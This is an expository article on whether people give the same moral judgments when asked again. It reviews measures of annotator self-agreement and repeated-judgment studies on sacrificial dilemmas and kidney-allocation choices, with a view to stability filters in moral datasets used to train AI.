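# Repeated annotation and counterbalanced paraphrases as stability filters in moral datasets

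## Repeats, paraphrases and counterbalancing, and how they are measured

A moral dataset is a collection of human judgments about what is right, wrong, harmful or preferable. Psychologists use these datasets to study moral thinking, and AI developers use them to train and test models. Each entry records an item (a scenario, a text, or a pair of options) and the answer of an annotator, the person who judged it. Most projects ask an annotator about each item only once, so the dataset doesn't show whether the same person would give the same answer a week later. To find out, researchers ask again, reword the item, or change the order in which items or options appear.

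### Why the same person answers differently

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in an online survey which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Patient A would gain 25 years of life, has two elderly dependents, has waited five years, could work 10 hours a week afterwards and has a normal weight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependent, has waited seven years, could work 30 hours a week and is overweight. An annotator might pick A on Monday and B on Thursday, even though every fact about the patients is the same.

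She may not have been paying attention on one of the two days. Researchers usually guard against this with attention checks. Boerstler and colleagues included patients who would supposedly lose years of life by getting the kidney, and discarded all answers from any session in which the participant failed such a check. Or perhaps the choice was a close call for her. If she gives each feature a weight and adds them up, A's extra years may count for almost exactly as much as B's longer wait and working hours combined, and then a passing mood can change her answer. Careless answers should be quick and should appear on easy items too, whereas reversals on close calls should cluster where the totals nearly tie.

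The presentation could also be responsible, if A was on the left on Monday and on the right on Thursday, or if the second version worded the same facts differently. Or she may have changed her mind. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of kidney decisions, two participants changed their view on whether dependents matter when the researchers asked for their reasons, and another came to treat working hours as a stand-in for quality of life after the transplant.

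Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, argue that an AI system meant to follow people's moral preferences should follow legitimate changes of view and ignore changes caused by fatigue or lapses of attention. Asking the same question again can show that an answer changed, but not why. There is some evidence that reasons are not the usual cause. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a capstone project at Duke University, compared three sets of moral judgments and found changes that were hard to explain as people changing their minds for reasons.

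### Why anyone wants stable judgments

The philosophical motive goes back to John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he wanted to test moral principles against "considered judgments", which people make under good conditions. The judge must be safe from the consequences of the verdict and have nothing to gain from it. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably not an especially difficult one, and the judge must have looked carefully into the facts, feel certain, and decide without consciously applying an ethical principle. The judgment must also be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places must have decided similar cases the same way. If they decide one way one day and another way the next, Rawls counts none of those judgments as considered.

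This condition combines agreement with oneself and agreement with others, which datasets measure separately. A label that stays the same when an annotator sees the item again therefore meets at most half of one of Rawls's seven conditions. It will usually fail another entirely, because Rawls excluded all hypothetical cases and most dataset items are hypothetical.

Rawls later built considered judgments into reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments to each other until they fit. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, explain why instability is a problem for this method. Someone who holds on Monday that a promise ought to be kept, and on Thursday that the same promise ought to be broken, cannot be right both times. Without an independent way of telling which judgment is correct, neither is good evidence for a principle. They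 exempt reasoned changes of mind, which philosophers generally welcome.

Rawls was willing to discard moral judgments that people make with hesitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives Joseph Raz's objection that this seems self-defeating if the aim is to describe a person's moral capacity, and that weak judgments will probably drop out during reflection anyway. The entry gives the example of a person with far-right commitments who also feels a weak pull towards equality. Filtering by confidence would remove the judgments that might have corrected the rest. The objection seems stronger for datasets, because they have no later stage of reflection at which a discarded answer could be restored.

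Measurement theory gives a more modest reason to check stability. Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to reliability in text coding, separates stability (the same coder gets the same result again), reproducibility (different coders working independently get the same result, also called replicability) and accuracy (the result matches a trusted standard). He ranks evidence of stability as the weakest and evidence of accuracy as the strongest. Moral items rarely have a standard that everyone trusts, so their accuracy usually can't be assessed. But unstable coders also reduce reproducibility and accuracy.

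### Asking again, rewording, reordering

Repeated annotation means presenting the same item to the same annotator more than once. The interval is hard to choose because she may answer from memory after five minutes, and may have changed her mind for good reasons after a year. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, waited two weeks before asking people to label the same texts again. Researchers also disguise the repeat. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the patients' features and the side on which each patient appeared, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names. Disguise may matter less when the items are complicated. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, studied surveys in which people choose between two profiles with randomly assigned attributes. They mostly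 repeated a choice moments later, and none of their 9,472 respondents reported noticing the repetition.

A paraphrase is a reworded version of an item that is meant to leave everything morally relevant unchanged. For example, "a 10% chance that the patient's body rejects the kidney" becomes "a 90% chance that it accepts the kidney". If the annotator's choice changes with the wording, that is a framing effect. But people can disagree about whether two wordings are morally equivalent, and an annotator who reacts to a paraphrase may have seen a difference that its writer did not intend.

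Counterbalancing means varying the order of items or the position of options so that no answer benefits from where it appears. A researcher can do this across people or within one person, and the two methods measure different things. Suppose 1,000 people see the kidney pair with A on the left and another 1,000 see it with A on the right. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second choose A, the average of 55% favours neither side, and it may be enough to estimate what the population prefers.

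The 10-point gap, however, does not show how many people the layout influenced. Perhaps 10% of people always take the patient on the left and everyone else ignores position. Or perhaps 50% always take the left, 40% always take the right, and the remaining 10% choose A on the merits. Both populations produce 60% and 50%. Telling them apart requires showing both layouts to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue more generally, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, that comparing separate groups is not enough to estimate how far framing effects extend.

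The position of the options can also distort self-agreement on repeated items. Clayton and colleagues swap the left and right options on the repeat, so someone who always clicks on the left shows no self-agreement. If the layout stayed fixed, that person would show perfect self-agreement.

### What a filter drops

A stability filter is a rule that drops or down-weights answers, items or annotators after a failed repeat or paraphrase check. Which of the three it drops makes a large difference. If 100 annotators each judge 10 items twice, they produce 1,000 pairs of answers. Suppose everyone gives the same answer both times on nine of the items, and half the annotators change their answer on the tenth.

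- Dropping the inconsistent answers removes 50 pairs.
- Dropping the unstable item removes 100 pairs, half of them from people who had no trouble with it.
- Dropping every annotator who changed an answer removes 500 pairs, of which 450 were perfectly consistent.

Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, describes testing annotators on a sample, eliminating the inconsistent ones, and assuming that the rest will be consistent on everything else, which may not be true. An attention check is a weaker test than a repeat, and passing one guarantees little. Clayton and colleagues removed people who failed such a check and still allowed for errors among those who passed.

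### The measures

Self-agreement, or intra-annotator agreement, is the share of repeated items on which an annotator gives the same answer as before. If she judges 20 items twice and 15 answers match, her self-agreement is 75%. Abercrombie and colleagues use this raw percentage as their main measure because researchers who skip the check implicitly assume 100%, and the percentage shows how far off that assumption is. They also compare it with agreement between annotators in a grid meant to separate subjective items from ambiguous ones.

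Raw percentages flatter lopsided data. Take an annotator who calls 90 of 100 texts harmful in each round and matches her earlier answer on 88. If her second-round labels had nothing to do with the texts, she would still match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement minus the agreement one would expect by chance, and divides by one minus the chance agreement:

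kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

Another annotator also gives 88 of 100 texts the same label in both rounds, but calls half the texts harmful in each round. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is 0.76.

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa rewards systematic disagreement. For example, if two annotators each judge 100 items twice and change 40 answers, they can get different kappas depending on the direction of the changes. The first calls 60 items harmful in both rounds, with 20 changes in each direction, and gets a kappa of 0.17. The second goes from 80 harmful items to 40, always changing in the same direction, and gets a higher kappa of 0.29 even though their standard has drifted. Hayes and Krippendorff also object to raw percentages, because matching is harder with more categories, so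 75% on a yes-or-no question means something different from 75% on a seven-point scale. They recommend Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle missing answers, ordered scales and any number of observers.

Chance also limits the transitivity test that Amidei proposes in place of repeats. An annotator who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should not prefer Z to X, and checking this needs no second session. But when annotators must choose one option each time, with no ties, six of the eight possible patterns over three pairs are transitive, so someone answering at random would pass 75% of the time. Amidei accepts that the measure does not suit forced choices.

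For ratings on a scale, psychologists usually report a test-retest correlation, which shows whether the people who gave higher ratings the first time also gave higher ratings the second time. If five people rate an act 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and a week later 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1.0, although nobody repeated a rating and one person changed sides by crossing the midpoint of 4. If four people rate an act 6, 7, 6 and 7, and later 7, 6, 7 and 6, the correlation is −1.0, although nobody changed sides. Psychometricians often treat 0.70 as adequate, but this is only a convention. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong find it hard to say what a lower figure would mean for whether philosophers should trust the judgments, and they also count the people who switch sides.

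Response stability is the share of all presentations of an item on which a person gave their own most frequent answer. Boerstler and colleagues give the example of a participant who chooses one patient 8 times out of 10 and is therefore 80% stable. With two options, stability cannot fall below 50%, and random answers score higher than that on average, especially when there are few presentations. A person who tosses a coin each time will average 75% stability after two presentations and about 62% after ten.

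### Converting between the scales

Response stability and self-agreement give different numbers for the same behaviour. The participant who chose one patient 8 times out of 10 gave ten answers, which form 45 pairs. Both answers are the usual one in 28 pairs and the unusual one in 1 pair. The participant's self-agreement is 29 matching pairs out of 45, or 64%, while their response stability is 80%.

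A simple formula gives the general relation for items with two options. Suppose a person gives their usual answer with probability q, independently each time. Two answers match if both are the usual one, which has probability q × q, or if both are the other one, which has probability (1 − q) × (1 − q). Therefore:

self-agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Clayton and colleagues use the same formula written in terms of the error rate τ = 1 − q, as 1 − 2τ(1 − τ). Solving it for τ gives the rate of departures from the usual answer:

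τ = (1 − √(2 × self-agreement − 1)) / 2

If self-agreement is 75%, the square root is √0.5, or about 0.71, and τ is about 0.15. So a person who contradicts themselves on a quarter of repeats departs from their usual answer about 15% of the time. The contradiction rate is higher because a departure on just one of the two occasions makes the answers differ.

Over many presentations, response stability settles close to q, so the formula converts one scale into the other.

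| Response stability (q) | Departures from the usual answer | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 58% |
| 80% | 20% | 68% |
| 86% | 14% | 76% |
| 90% | 10% | 82% |
| 95% | 5% | 91% |

The kidney pair described earlier had an average response stability of 86% in the survey by Boerstler and colleagues. By this formula, that is about the same as self-agreement of 76%, so figures on the two scales are comparable only after conversion.

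The formula also applies to agreement between people. If two annotators have the same usual answer and each gives it 85% of the time, they will agree with each other about 75% of the time, as often as each agrees with themselves. A researcher who asked each of them only once could easily mistake the remaining 25% for a difference in values.

The conversion is less exact for group averages, because people differ. Self-agreement of 75% could come from a group in which everyone departs from their usual answer 15% of the time. It could also come from a group in which half the people always give the same answer and the other half choose between two answers at random, in which case departures make up 25% of all answers. The lowest departure rate that fits is therefore 15%. Converting average response stability into self-agreement is also inexact. If half a group has a response stability of 100%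 and the other half 72%, the average stability is 86% and the average self-agreement is 80%. If everyone had a stability of 86%, self-agreement would be 76%.

The other weak assumption is that an annotator's repeated answers are independent. An annotator who remembers her first answer and repeats it will look more stable than she is. A real change of mind violates the assumption differently. If she chooses A in the first five sessions and B in the last five, her response stability is 50%, the lowest possible, even though eight of her nine repeat answers match the one before.

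## Sacrificial dilemmas judged three times, a week apart

An annotator who reverses her answer after a week may have slipped or changed her mind. Asking a third time helps distinguish the two, because a change of mind should last and a slip usually won't. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people three times, a week apart, to judge sacrificial dilemmas, which are scenarios where someone can save several people by causing another person's death.

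The researchers recruited 461 people, almost all British, through the paid survey site Prolific. Participants read six dilemmas in which one death would save five people, and rated whether the character should act on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" (1) to "Definitely should not do it" (7), with "Neither" at 4. They judged the same dilemmas two more times, at intervals of 6 to 8 days. After dropouts and failed attention checks, 288 people remained for the first comparison and 241 for the second.

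Each participant saw the dilemmas in a random order that stayed the same each week, so a change of order cannot explain any of the changed answers. But this design cannot show whether a person's answers depend on the order.

### Three numbers for the same answers

Between the first two waves, the average test-retest correlation was .66, and participants changed 49% of their ratings. About 24% of all ratings changed only in strength, 11% moved onto or off "Neither", and 14% switched between "should" and "should not".

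The correlation depends on how much people differ from each other and how much each person's judgments change, so it can be low even when few people switch sides.

| Dilemma | Proposed act | Correlation | Any change | Switched sides | Average size of a switch (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Lure a shark away from five swimmers and towards one | .62 | 55% | 16% | 3.4 |
| Gas | Divert poison gas from five workers to one | .55 | 56% | 20% | 3.4 |
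| Footbridge | Push a man off a bridge to stop a railroad car | .72 | 48% | 10% | 3.4 |
| Transplant | Kill a patient to give five others his organs | .61 | 30% | 8% | 4.6 |
| Expedition | Kill a fellow hostage so that the others can escape | .66 | 55% | 16% | 3.2 |
| Baby | Smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the group | .74 | 51% | 12% | 3.4 |

Transplant had the fewest changes of any kind, but its correlation was the second lowest, probably because most people firmly reject killing the patient. When nearly everyone gives similar ratings, a few large changes are enough to lower the correlation.

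For a dataset with yes/no labels, the 14% contradiction rate matters most, because a move from 6 to 7 would not change the label. It is probably an underestimate, since a yes/no question has no "Neither" option. If people who chose "Neither" had picked a side at random instead, about half of the 11 pairs that moved onto or off the midpoint would also have become contradictions, bringing the total close to 20%. By the conversion formula given earlier, a 14% contradiction rate means people depart from their usual answer about 8% of the time, and a 20% rate means about 11%.

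Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest a two-option scale for future studies. They worry that a rating one step from the midpoint may come from someone who is basically undecided. Such ratings can't account for all the switches, because the smallest possible switch is two points (from 3 to 5) and the average switch was 3.6.

### Looking for an explanation

Only 45% of the changes in strength were towards the ends of the scale, about what one would expect if the direction were random. This suggests that greater confidence the second time does not explain them, since it should have made most of those ratings more extreme. The test is weak because the researchers did not ask about confidence directly. Greater confidence also could not explain why anyone switched sides.

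They spent more effort on the possibility that people had changed their minds for reasons, and tested it in three ways:

- They checked whether changes lasted. Participants who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two waves had about five times the odds of switching again before the third.
- They measured how open people are to revising their beliefs, how much they enjoy thinking, and how well they resist tempting wrong answers to puzzles. Openness did not predict switching. The other two measures had very weak effects, in opposite directions.
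- They asked participants directly. About 16% said that they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. These people accounted for only 19% of the switches between the first two waves.

The first result is less decisive than it looks. If no lasting change happens between waves and all three answers are equally noisy, someone who answered "yes" and then "no" is equally likely to give either answer in the third week, so half of those who switch should switch again. If every switch were a lasting change of mind, only about 12% should switch again, since that was the overall switching rate between the second and third waves.

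Fivefold odds imply that roughly a third of switches were followed by another. Rehren earlier reported odds of 7.6 for the same experiment, which would raise that share to nearly two fifths. Both figures lie between the two extremes, so some of the changes may well have lasted. The conversion from odds to shares is rough, because the statistical models also adjusted for differences between people and dilemmas, and because someone who ends up on "Neither" has not returned to the old answer or kept the new one. Rehren also concedes that a person could have had good reasons for changing twice.

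Switching was spread across many participants rather than confined to a small erratic group. Across the six dilemmas, 46% of people never switched sides, 33% switched once, 16% twice and about 5% more often. If everyone had been equally likely to switch on a given dilemma, about 41% would never have switched and 40% would have switched once, which is fairly close to the observed figures. A filter that dropped every annotator with at least one switch would remove 54% of the participants, even though they had stayed on the same side in an average of four and a half of their six dilemmas.

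Carelessness is harder to rule out. The attention check looked like another dilemma but ended with an instruction to select a particular answer. Of the 356 people who passed it in the first wave and returned for the second, 68 then failed it. So people who are careful one week may be careless the next, and some who passed the check must have read other dilemmas carelessly.

If careless people answer at random, they should cause about the same rate of switching on every dilemma. The rate for Transplant was 8%, so random answers can explain at most 8 of the 20 percentage points for Gas, and the rest must depend on the dilemma itself. The switches on Transplant also look more like misreading than close calls, because people who switched moved 4.6 points on average, most of the way across the scale.

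Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not test whether temporary circumstances affected people's judgments. Their examples include being tired, being drunk, and sitting next to a smelly trash can.

### Are dilemmas unusually unstable?

Sacrificial dilemmas involve a conflict between serious moral concerns, so Rehren expected people to waver over them more than over ordinary moral statements. To check, he used earlier studies that had given people the same questionnaire more than once. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, with statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed." The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire covers seven areas, including family, property and bravery.

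| Judgments | Time between waves | Correlations | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrificial dilemmas, first to second wave | 6–8 days | .67 | 14% |
| Sacrificial dilemmas, second to third wave | 6–8 days | .74 | 12% |
| Moral Foundations, first study | 37 days | .68 to .82 | – |
| Moral Foundations, second study | 30 days | .46 to .75 | – |
| Moral Foundations, third study, first to second wave | 2.5 years | .68 to .73 | 13% to 20% |
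| Moral Foundations, third study, second to third wave | 1 year | .73 to .83 | 10% to 15% |
| Morality-as-Cooperation | 30 days | .66 to .87 | – |

Each questionnaire's range covers its different moral areas. The dilemmas fall well within these ranges, and Rehren concluded that dilemmas are not unusual in this respect.

The comparison favors the dilemmas, however, because participants judged them again after only a week, while the questionnaire studies waited between a month and two and a half years. As far as Rehren could tell, the other researchers also screened out careless participants less strictly than he did. Both differences should make the questionnaires look less stable than they would under the same conditions, so answers to general moral statements may be more stable than verdicts on dilemmas after all. To find out, researchers would need to give both to the same people at the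 same interval.

Tests from an older tradition, which score the level of people's moral reasoning, also vary in reliability. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite correlations of .44 for one and .72 for another.

Helzer and colleagues (2017) drew a much more optimistic conclusion from what looks like the same result. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, they asked 122 adults yes/no questions about five sacrificial dilemmas, then again at least eight days later. The correlation between the two sessions was .66, and they described people's moral judgments as "robustly consistent".

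But they correlated each person's average over all five dilemmas, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the ratings of each dilemma separately and then averaged the correlations. Someone who approves of the sacrifice in dilemmas 1, 2 and 3 the first time, and in dilemmas 3, 4 and 5 the second time, averages 60% both times, despite changing four of the five answers. Averaging usually cancels out much of the noise, so a correlation of .66 for averages probably means that the single answers were less stable than in the later study.

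The two conclusions are compatible if one is about a person's general willingness to sacrifice one person for five and the other is about their verdict on a single dilemma. A researcher can get a fairly steady score for general willingness by using several dilemmas, but that doesn't make the individual verdicts stored in a dataset any steadier. Some psychologists have used a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that about one in seven of those people would be classified differently a week later.

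Moral conviction also seems to affect stability. Luttrell and Togans (2021) followed people's attitudes to 19 topics in five longitudinal studies. The more someone regarded an attitude as a moral matter, the more stable it was, even after controlling for certainty, ambivalence and importance, though the strength of the effect varied by topic. These were attitudes to whole topics, which people may have held for years, whereas most people have never faced a decision like the one in the footbridge dilemma.

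### Measurement error or unstable judgments?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider the possibility that people's real moral judgments are stable but surveys measure them badly. Critics of this research have long argued that participants don't take far-fetched scenarios seriously enough to judge them as they would in real life. The alternative is that the survey answers are accurate and many people have no settled opinion about these cases. That would be worse for moral philosophers who use verdicts on dilemmas as evidence, because better surveys would not help them.

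Varying the time between repeats can help separate misclicks and misreadings from changes in mood or opinion. Such errors should be as common after ten minutes as after a week, whereas moods and opinions need time to change. In an experiment in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026), people judged personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. A control group judged each conflict, chose a topic for it, and then judged it again. Only 5.3% of the second responses had a different verdict or lower confidence, so at most 5.3% had a different verdict.

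This is well below 14%, which suggests that slips are not the main cause of the changes after a week. But the conflicts differed from sacrificial dilemmas, and people could easily remember what they had just answered. A better design repeats the same items within a session and across sessions, as Keswani and colleagues did with choices between kidney patients.

If people were gradually changing their views, they should contradict themselves more often after two years than after a week. The questionnaire figures are no higher than a similar amount of noise on every occasion would produce. They fell from 13–20% over two and a half years to 10–15% over one year, but the rate for dilemmas also fell between the first and second intervals, which were equally long. Familiarity with the items may explain both declines.

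Random error also would not normally shift the average rating in one direction. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, participants judged dilemmas in two sessions and rated the sacrifices as less acceptable overall in the second. Something about repeating the task, or about the second session, must therefore have influenced their judgments.

There is also evidence that second answers can be better than first ones. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. The first time, people gave different ratings to the two cases in 62% of pairs. One group then judged the cases again, one at a time, and its average inconsistency score fell from 5.1 to 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 25. The score fell further, from 5.1 to 3.0, for people who saw both cases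 of a pair on one screen.

If the changes in answers were only noise, the second round should have been as inconsistent as the first. People may have been correcting themselves, or they may have wanted to look consistent to the researchers. If they were correcting themselves, a filter that treats every changed answer as an error would throw out some of these corrections.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest an experiment: giving people arguments against their judgments between waves and seeing whether those judgments change more than others. *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar experiment. People made a choice in a dilemma, then read reasons for it, reasons against it, or both. The reasons usually weren't enough to make them revise their choice, so it is less likely that unprompted reflection caused most of the changes over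 a week.

Philosophers also disagree about how much instability is tolerable. Rehren quotes one who might accept being wrong in 20% of her moral judgments, and objects that nobody would accept this in science, where less is often at stake. He treats the share of people who switch as the share of unreliable judgments, but these differ. If there is a right answer, at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, so a switching rate of 14% shows only that at least 7% of the answers are wrong. The true figure could be far higher, because people can also give the same wrong answer every week.

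## Kidney allocation choices repeated over several sessions

Three answers per dilemma can show that many people waver, but they are too few to measure how steady any one person is. Boerstler and colleagues collected up to 20 answers per person to the same question. Their kidney choices also differ from the sacrificial dilemmas because one of the two patients gets the organ whatever the participant decides, whereas in the footbridge case the participant can decide that nobody should intervene. AI developers who survey people's moral preferences usually ask for this kind of choice between two options.

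Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks and chose between two patients 60 times in each. Six pairs appeared in every session, two were attention checks, and a computer generated the rest at random. Study One described the patients by four features (decades of life gained, child dependents, drinks per day before diagnosis and serious crimes) and included each repeated pair once per session. Study Two used five features and included each repeated pair twice per session. The researchers analysed only people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

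Keswani and colleagues ran a larger version with eight features and up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. They also showed six pairs twice in every session, and analysed responses from the 404 people who validly completed at least three sessions.

This is one of the controversial pairs from Study Two:

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
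| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Hours of work per week afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Participants chose A 53% of the time. They had reason to take the choice seriously. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024), which appears to use the same data, explains that participants knew the patient without the kidney would probably stay on dialysis and die within a year. In Study Two, participants also had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

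### How steady the answers were

Both studies report response stability, the share of presentations on which a person gave their more frequent answer. The three uncontroversial pairs in Study Two had average stabilities of 99.0% to 99.6%, and the three controversial ones 85.8% to 87.9%. To judge these figures, one has to compare them with pure guessing, which scores above 50% unless the answers happen to split evenly. For an even number of presentations, a guesser's average stability is:

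½ + ½ × (probability of an exact tie)

Over ten presentations, 252 of the 1,024 possible sequences of answers are ties, or about 25%, so the average is about 62%.

| Presentations | Probability of an exact tie | Average stability of a guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 6 | 31% | 66% |
| 10 | 25% | 62% |
| 20 | 18% | 59% |

A participant who finished every session of Study Two saw each repeated pair 20 times. A stability of 86% is therefore about two thirds of the way from the level expected from random guessing to perfect consistency.

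The 99% figure for uncontroversial pairs follows almost automatically from the agreement between participants. If 99% of all answers go to one patient, at most 1% of answers can depart from anyone's usual choice. The controversial pairs are more informative, because participants could have disagreed with each other completely while each gave the same answer every time. In fact, some participants changed their own answers.

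Participants also differed more than chance would explain. If everyone had given their usual answer to the pair in the table 86% of the time, their individual scores over 20 presentations would have had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points by chance. If a third of them had guessed and the rest had never wavered, the average would still have been 86%, but the standard deviation would have been about 20 points. The actual standard deviation was 14 points, so participants probably ranged from very steady to close to guessing.

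The spread also makes the conversion to self-agreement more exact, because the earlier formula can now allow for differences between people. For the pair in the table, the average departure rate is 13.6% and the standard deviation 14.4 points, which gives a contradiction rate of:

2 × (0.136 × 0.864 − 0.144²) ≈ 0.19

People contradicted themselves on about a fifth of repeats. This is close to the earlier estimate of 20% for sacrificial dilemmas without a neutral option, although the researchers picked this pair because they expected people to disagree about it.

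Only 5 of the 52 participants in Study Two never changed an answer to any of the six repeated pairs. This is a very strict standard, since each person saw up to 120 repeated presentations, and most participants were more than 90% stable on average. But if all participants had been equally likely to change their answers, probably none would have met that standard.

Answers were steadier in Study One, where the three pairs meant to be controversial had stability scores between 90% and 95%. Two of these pairs turned out not to be very controversial, and the third, on which people did disagree, had the lowest stability.

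In the larger study, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly all the features favored the same patient. They were less consistent when the features conflicted, as when Patient A was obese, had no children and had a clean record, while Patient B had a normal weight, three children, one drink a day and two convictions for serious crimes. Because participants saw each pair only 6 to 10 times, someone guessing at random would still have matched their own most frequent answer 62% to 66% of the time on average. A 20% departure rate, or 80% stability, is therefore less than halfway from guessing to perfect consistency.

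### Haste, complexity or close calls

Boerstler and colleagues tested three possible causes of changed answers, one of which was rushing. If people changed their answers because they were rushing, discarding the fastest answers should have raised the average stability. In Study Two it stayed about the same, at 93.1% for all repeated pairs, 93.0% without answers that took less than 3 seconds, and 92.1% without those that took less than 9. A dataset builder who removed fast answers from this study would have lost a lot of data without improving stability.

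On the controversial pairs, the answers that departed from a person's usual choice were in fact slower.

| Controversial pair | Usual answers, mean (median) seconds | Departures, mean (median) seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or 20 years of life gained | 10.0 (6) | 11.4 (8) |
| 10 or 20 years | 9.1 (6) | 13.7 (8) |
| 5 or 10 years | 9.1 (6) | 12.4 (8) |

This counts against haste as the main cause. It doesn't show that people were careful, because even among the slower answers, half took 8 seconds or less, which isn't long for comparing two people on five features. Everyone might have been more consistent after a minute's thought, but the study didn't test this, because it only compared quick answers with slightly slower ones.

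People seem to cope well with many differences between patients as long as most of those differences favor the same patient. In Study Two, all three controversial pairs differed in five features, but so did an uncontroversial pair with a stability of 99%. Keswani and colleagues provide a better test of whether the number of differences matters, although they designed their pairs for a different purpose. Their most stable pairs differed in all eight features, while some of the less stable ones differed in only four.

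That leaves close calls. To measure how close a choice was for a particular person, both teams used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of choices between two options. It works as follows:

1. For each feature, subtract Patient B's value from Patient A's.
2. Multiply each difference by a weight for how much this person cares about the feature, and add up the results. A positive total favors A and a negative one favors B.
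3. Treat the total as the logarithm of the odds that the person chooses A. A total of 0 means a 50% chance, and a total of 3 means about 95%.
4. Find the weights that best fit the person's actual choices.
5. Use these weights to calculate the total for each repeated pair, and ignore the sign. The closer it is to zero, the closer the call.

Suppose someone's weights are 0.2 per year of life, 1.2 per elderly dependent, 0.4 per year of waiting and 0.02 per hour of work, and she ignores body weight. For the pair in the first table, her total is −2.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.4, so she chooses A about 40% of the time. In one of the uncontroversial pairs, Patient A gains ten more years, has one more dependent and can work 30 more hours, and both have waited equally long. Her total is then 3.8, and she chooses A about 98% of the time. Her answers can therefore be very unstable on the first pair and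 almost perfectly stable on the second without any change in her values.

The pair in the table would be easier for an annotator who cares only about years of life. With a weight of 0.3 per year, their total is −3, and they choose B about 95% of the time. An item can therefore be a close call for one annotator and easy for another, which is a reason not to treat instability as a property of the item alone.

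Boerstler and colleagues found a correlation of .43 between stability and the size of the total on the controversial pairs. Keswani and colleagues also found that people's choices were less stable on pairs that were closer for them, and that people who used more features made less stable choices.

Each analysis has a weakness that the other avoids. Boerstler and colleagues fitted each person's weights to all of their answers, including those to the repeated pairs, so wavering on a repeated pair may have shifted the person's weights towards making it a close call. Keswani and colleagues left the repeated pairs out of the fitting. But Boerstler and colleagues rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, and Keswani and colleagues describe no such step. Without it, a person who answers erratically gets small weights, which make every choice look close for them. The regression by Keswani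 and colleagues allows people to differ in their general stability, which should remove some of this effect.

Since the two weaknesses are different and the results agree, the link with close calls is probably real. But a correlation of .43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in stability.

Layout may account for some of the remaining instability. The researchers disguised repeats by shuffling sides and features, so a repeated pair usually appeared in a different layout. A participant who clicks left whenever she is undecided will look unstable even if nothing about her changes, and so will one who gives extra weight to whichever feature comes first. The reported figures can't separate these effects from the effects of time, and they combine repeats from the same session with repeats from different days.

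A researcher could partly separate them with the raw answers. When a choice was presented twice, the patients should have stayed on the same sides about half the time, so the researcher could check whether people contradict themselves less often in those cases. The order of the features is harder to check, because eight features can appear in 40,320 orders and exact repeats would be extremely rare. It would be simpler to keep the layout fixed for a random half of the repeats.

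### Did people change how they decide?

Both teams also looked for changes in the rules that people seemed to follow. For each participant, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session's answers and checked how often the models predicted the same choice across all possible pairs of patients. They call this agreement between two of a participant's sessions "model stability."

In Study Two, average agreement was 79.6% with random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. Even a perfectly consistent person's models would not agree perfectly, because 60 answers are too few to determine the person's rule. To estimate this effect, the researchers simulated a participant who always gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, broke ties by the number of elderly dependents, and then followed a fixed list of further tie-breakers. This participant's models agreed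 88.6% of the time. Real people scored 9 points lower, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that participants changed how they decided between sessions.

This conclusion seems premature, because real people waver on close calls and the invented participant never does. Someone with fixed weights would still give somewhat different answers in each session, and models trained on those answers would differ too. A fairer baseline would be an invented participant with fixed weights and a realistic amount of randomness. If real people still scored lower, that would be evidence that their weights had changed.

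Boerstler and colleagues were also surprised that models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time, only about 6 points less than models of the same person in different sessions. But for the comparison between people, they trained each model on all of a person's sessions, which provided up to ten times as much data as a single session. Single-session models of different people would probably have agreed less, so the gap may understate how much more people resemble their earlier selves than they resemble each other.

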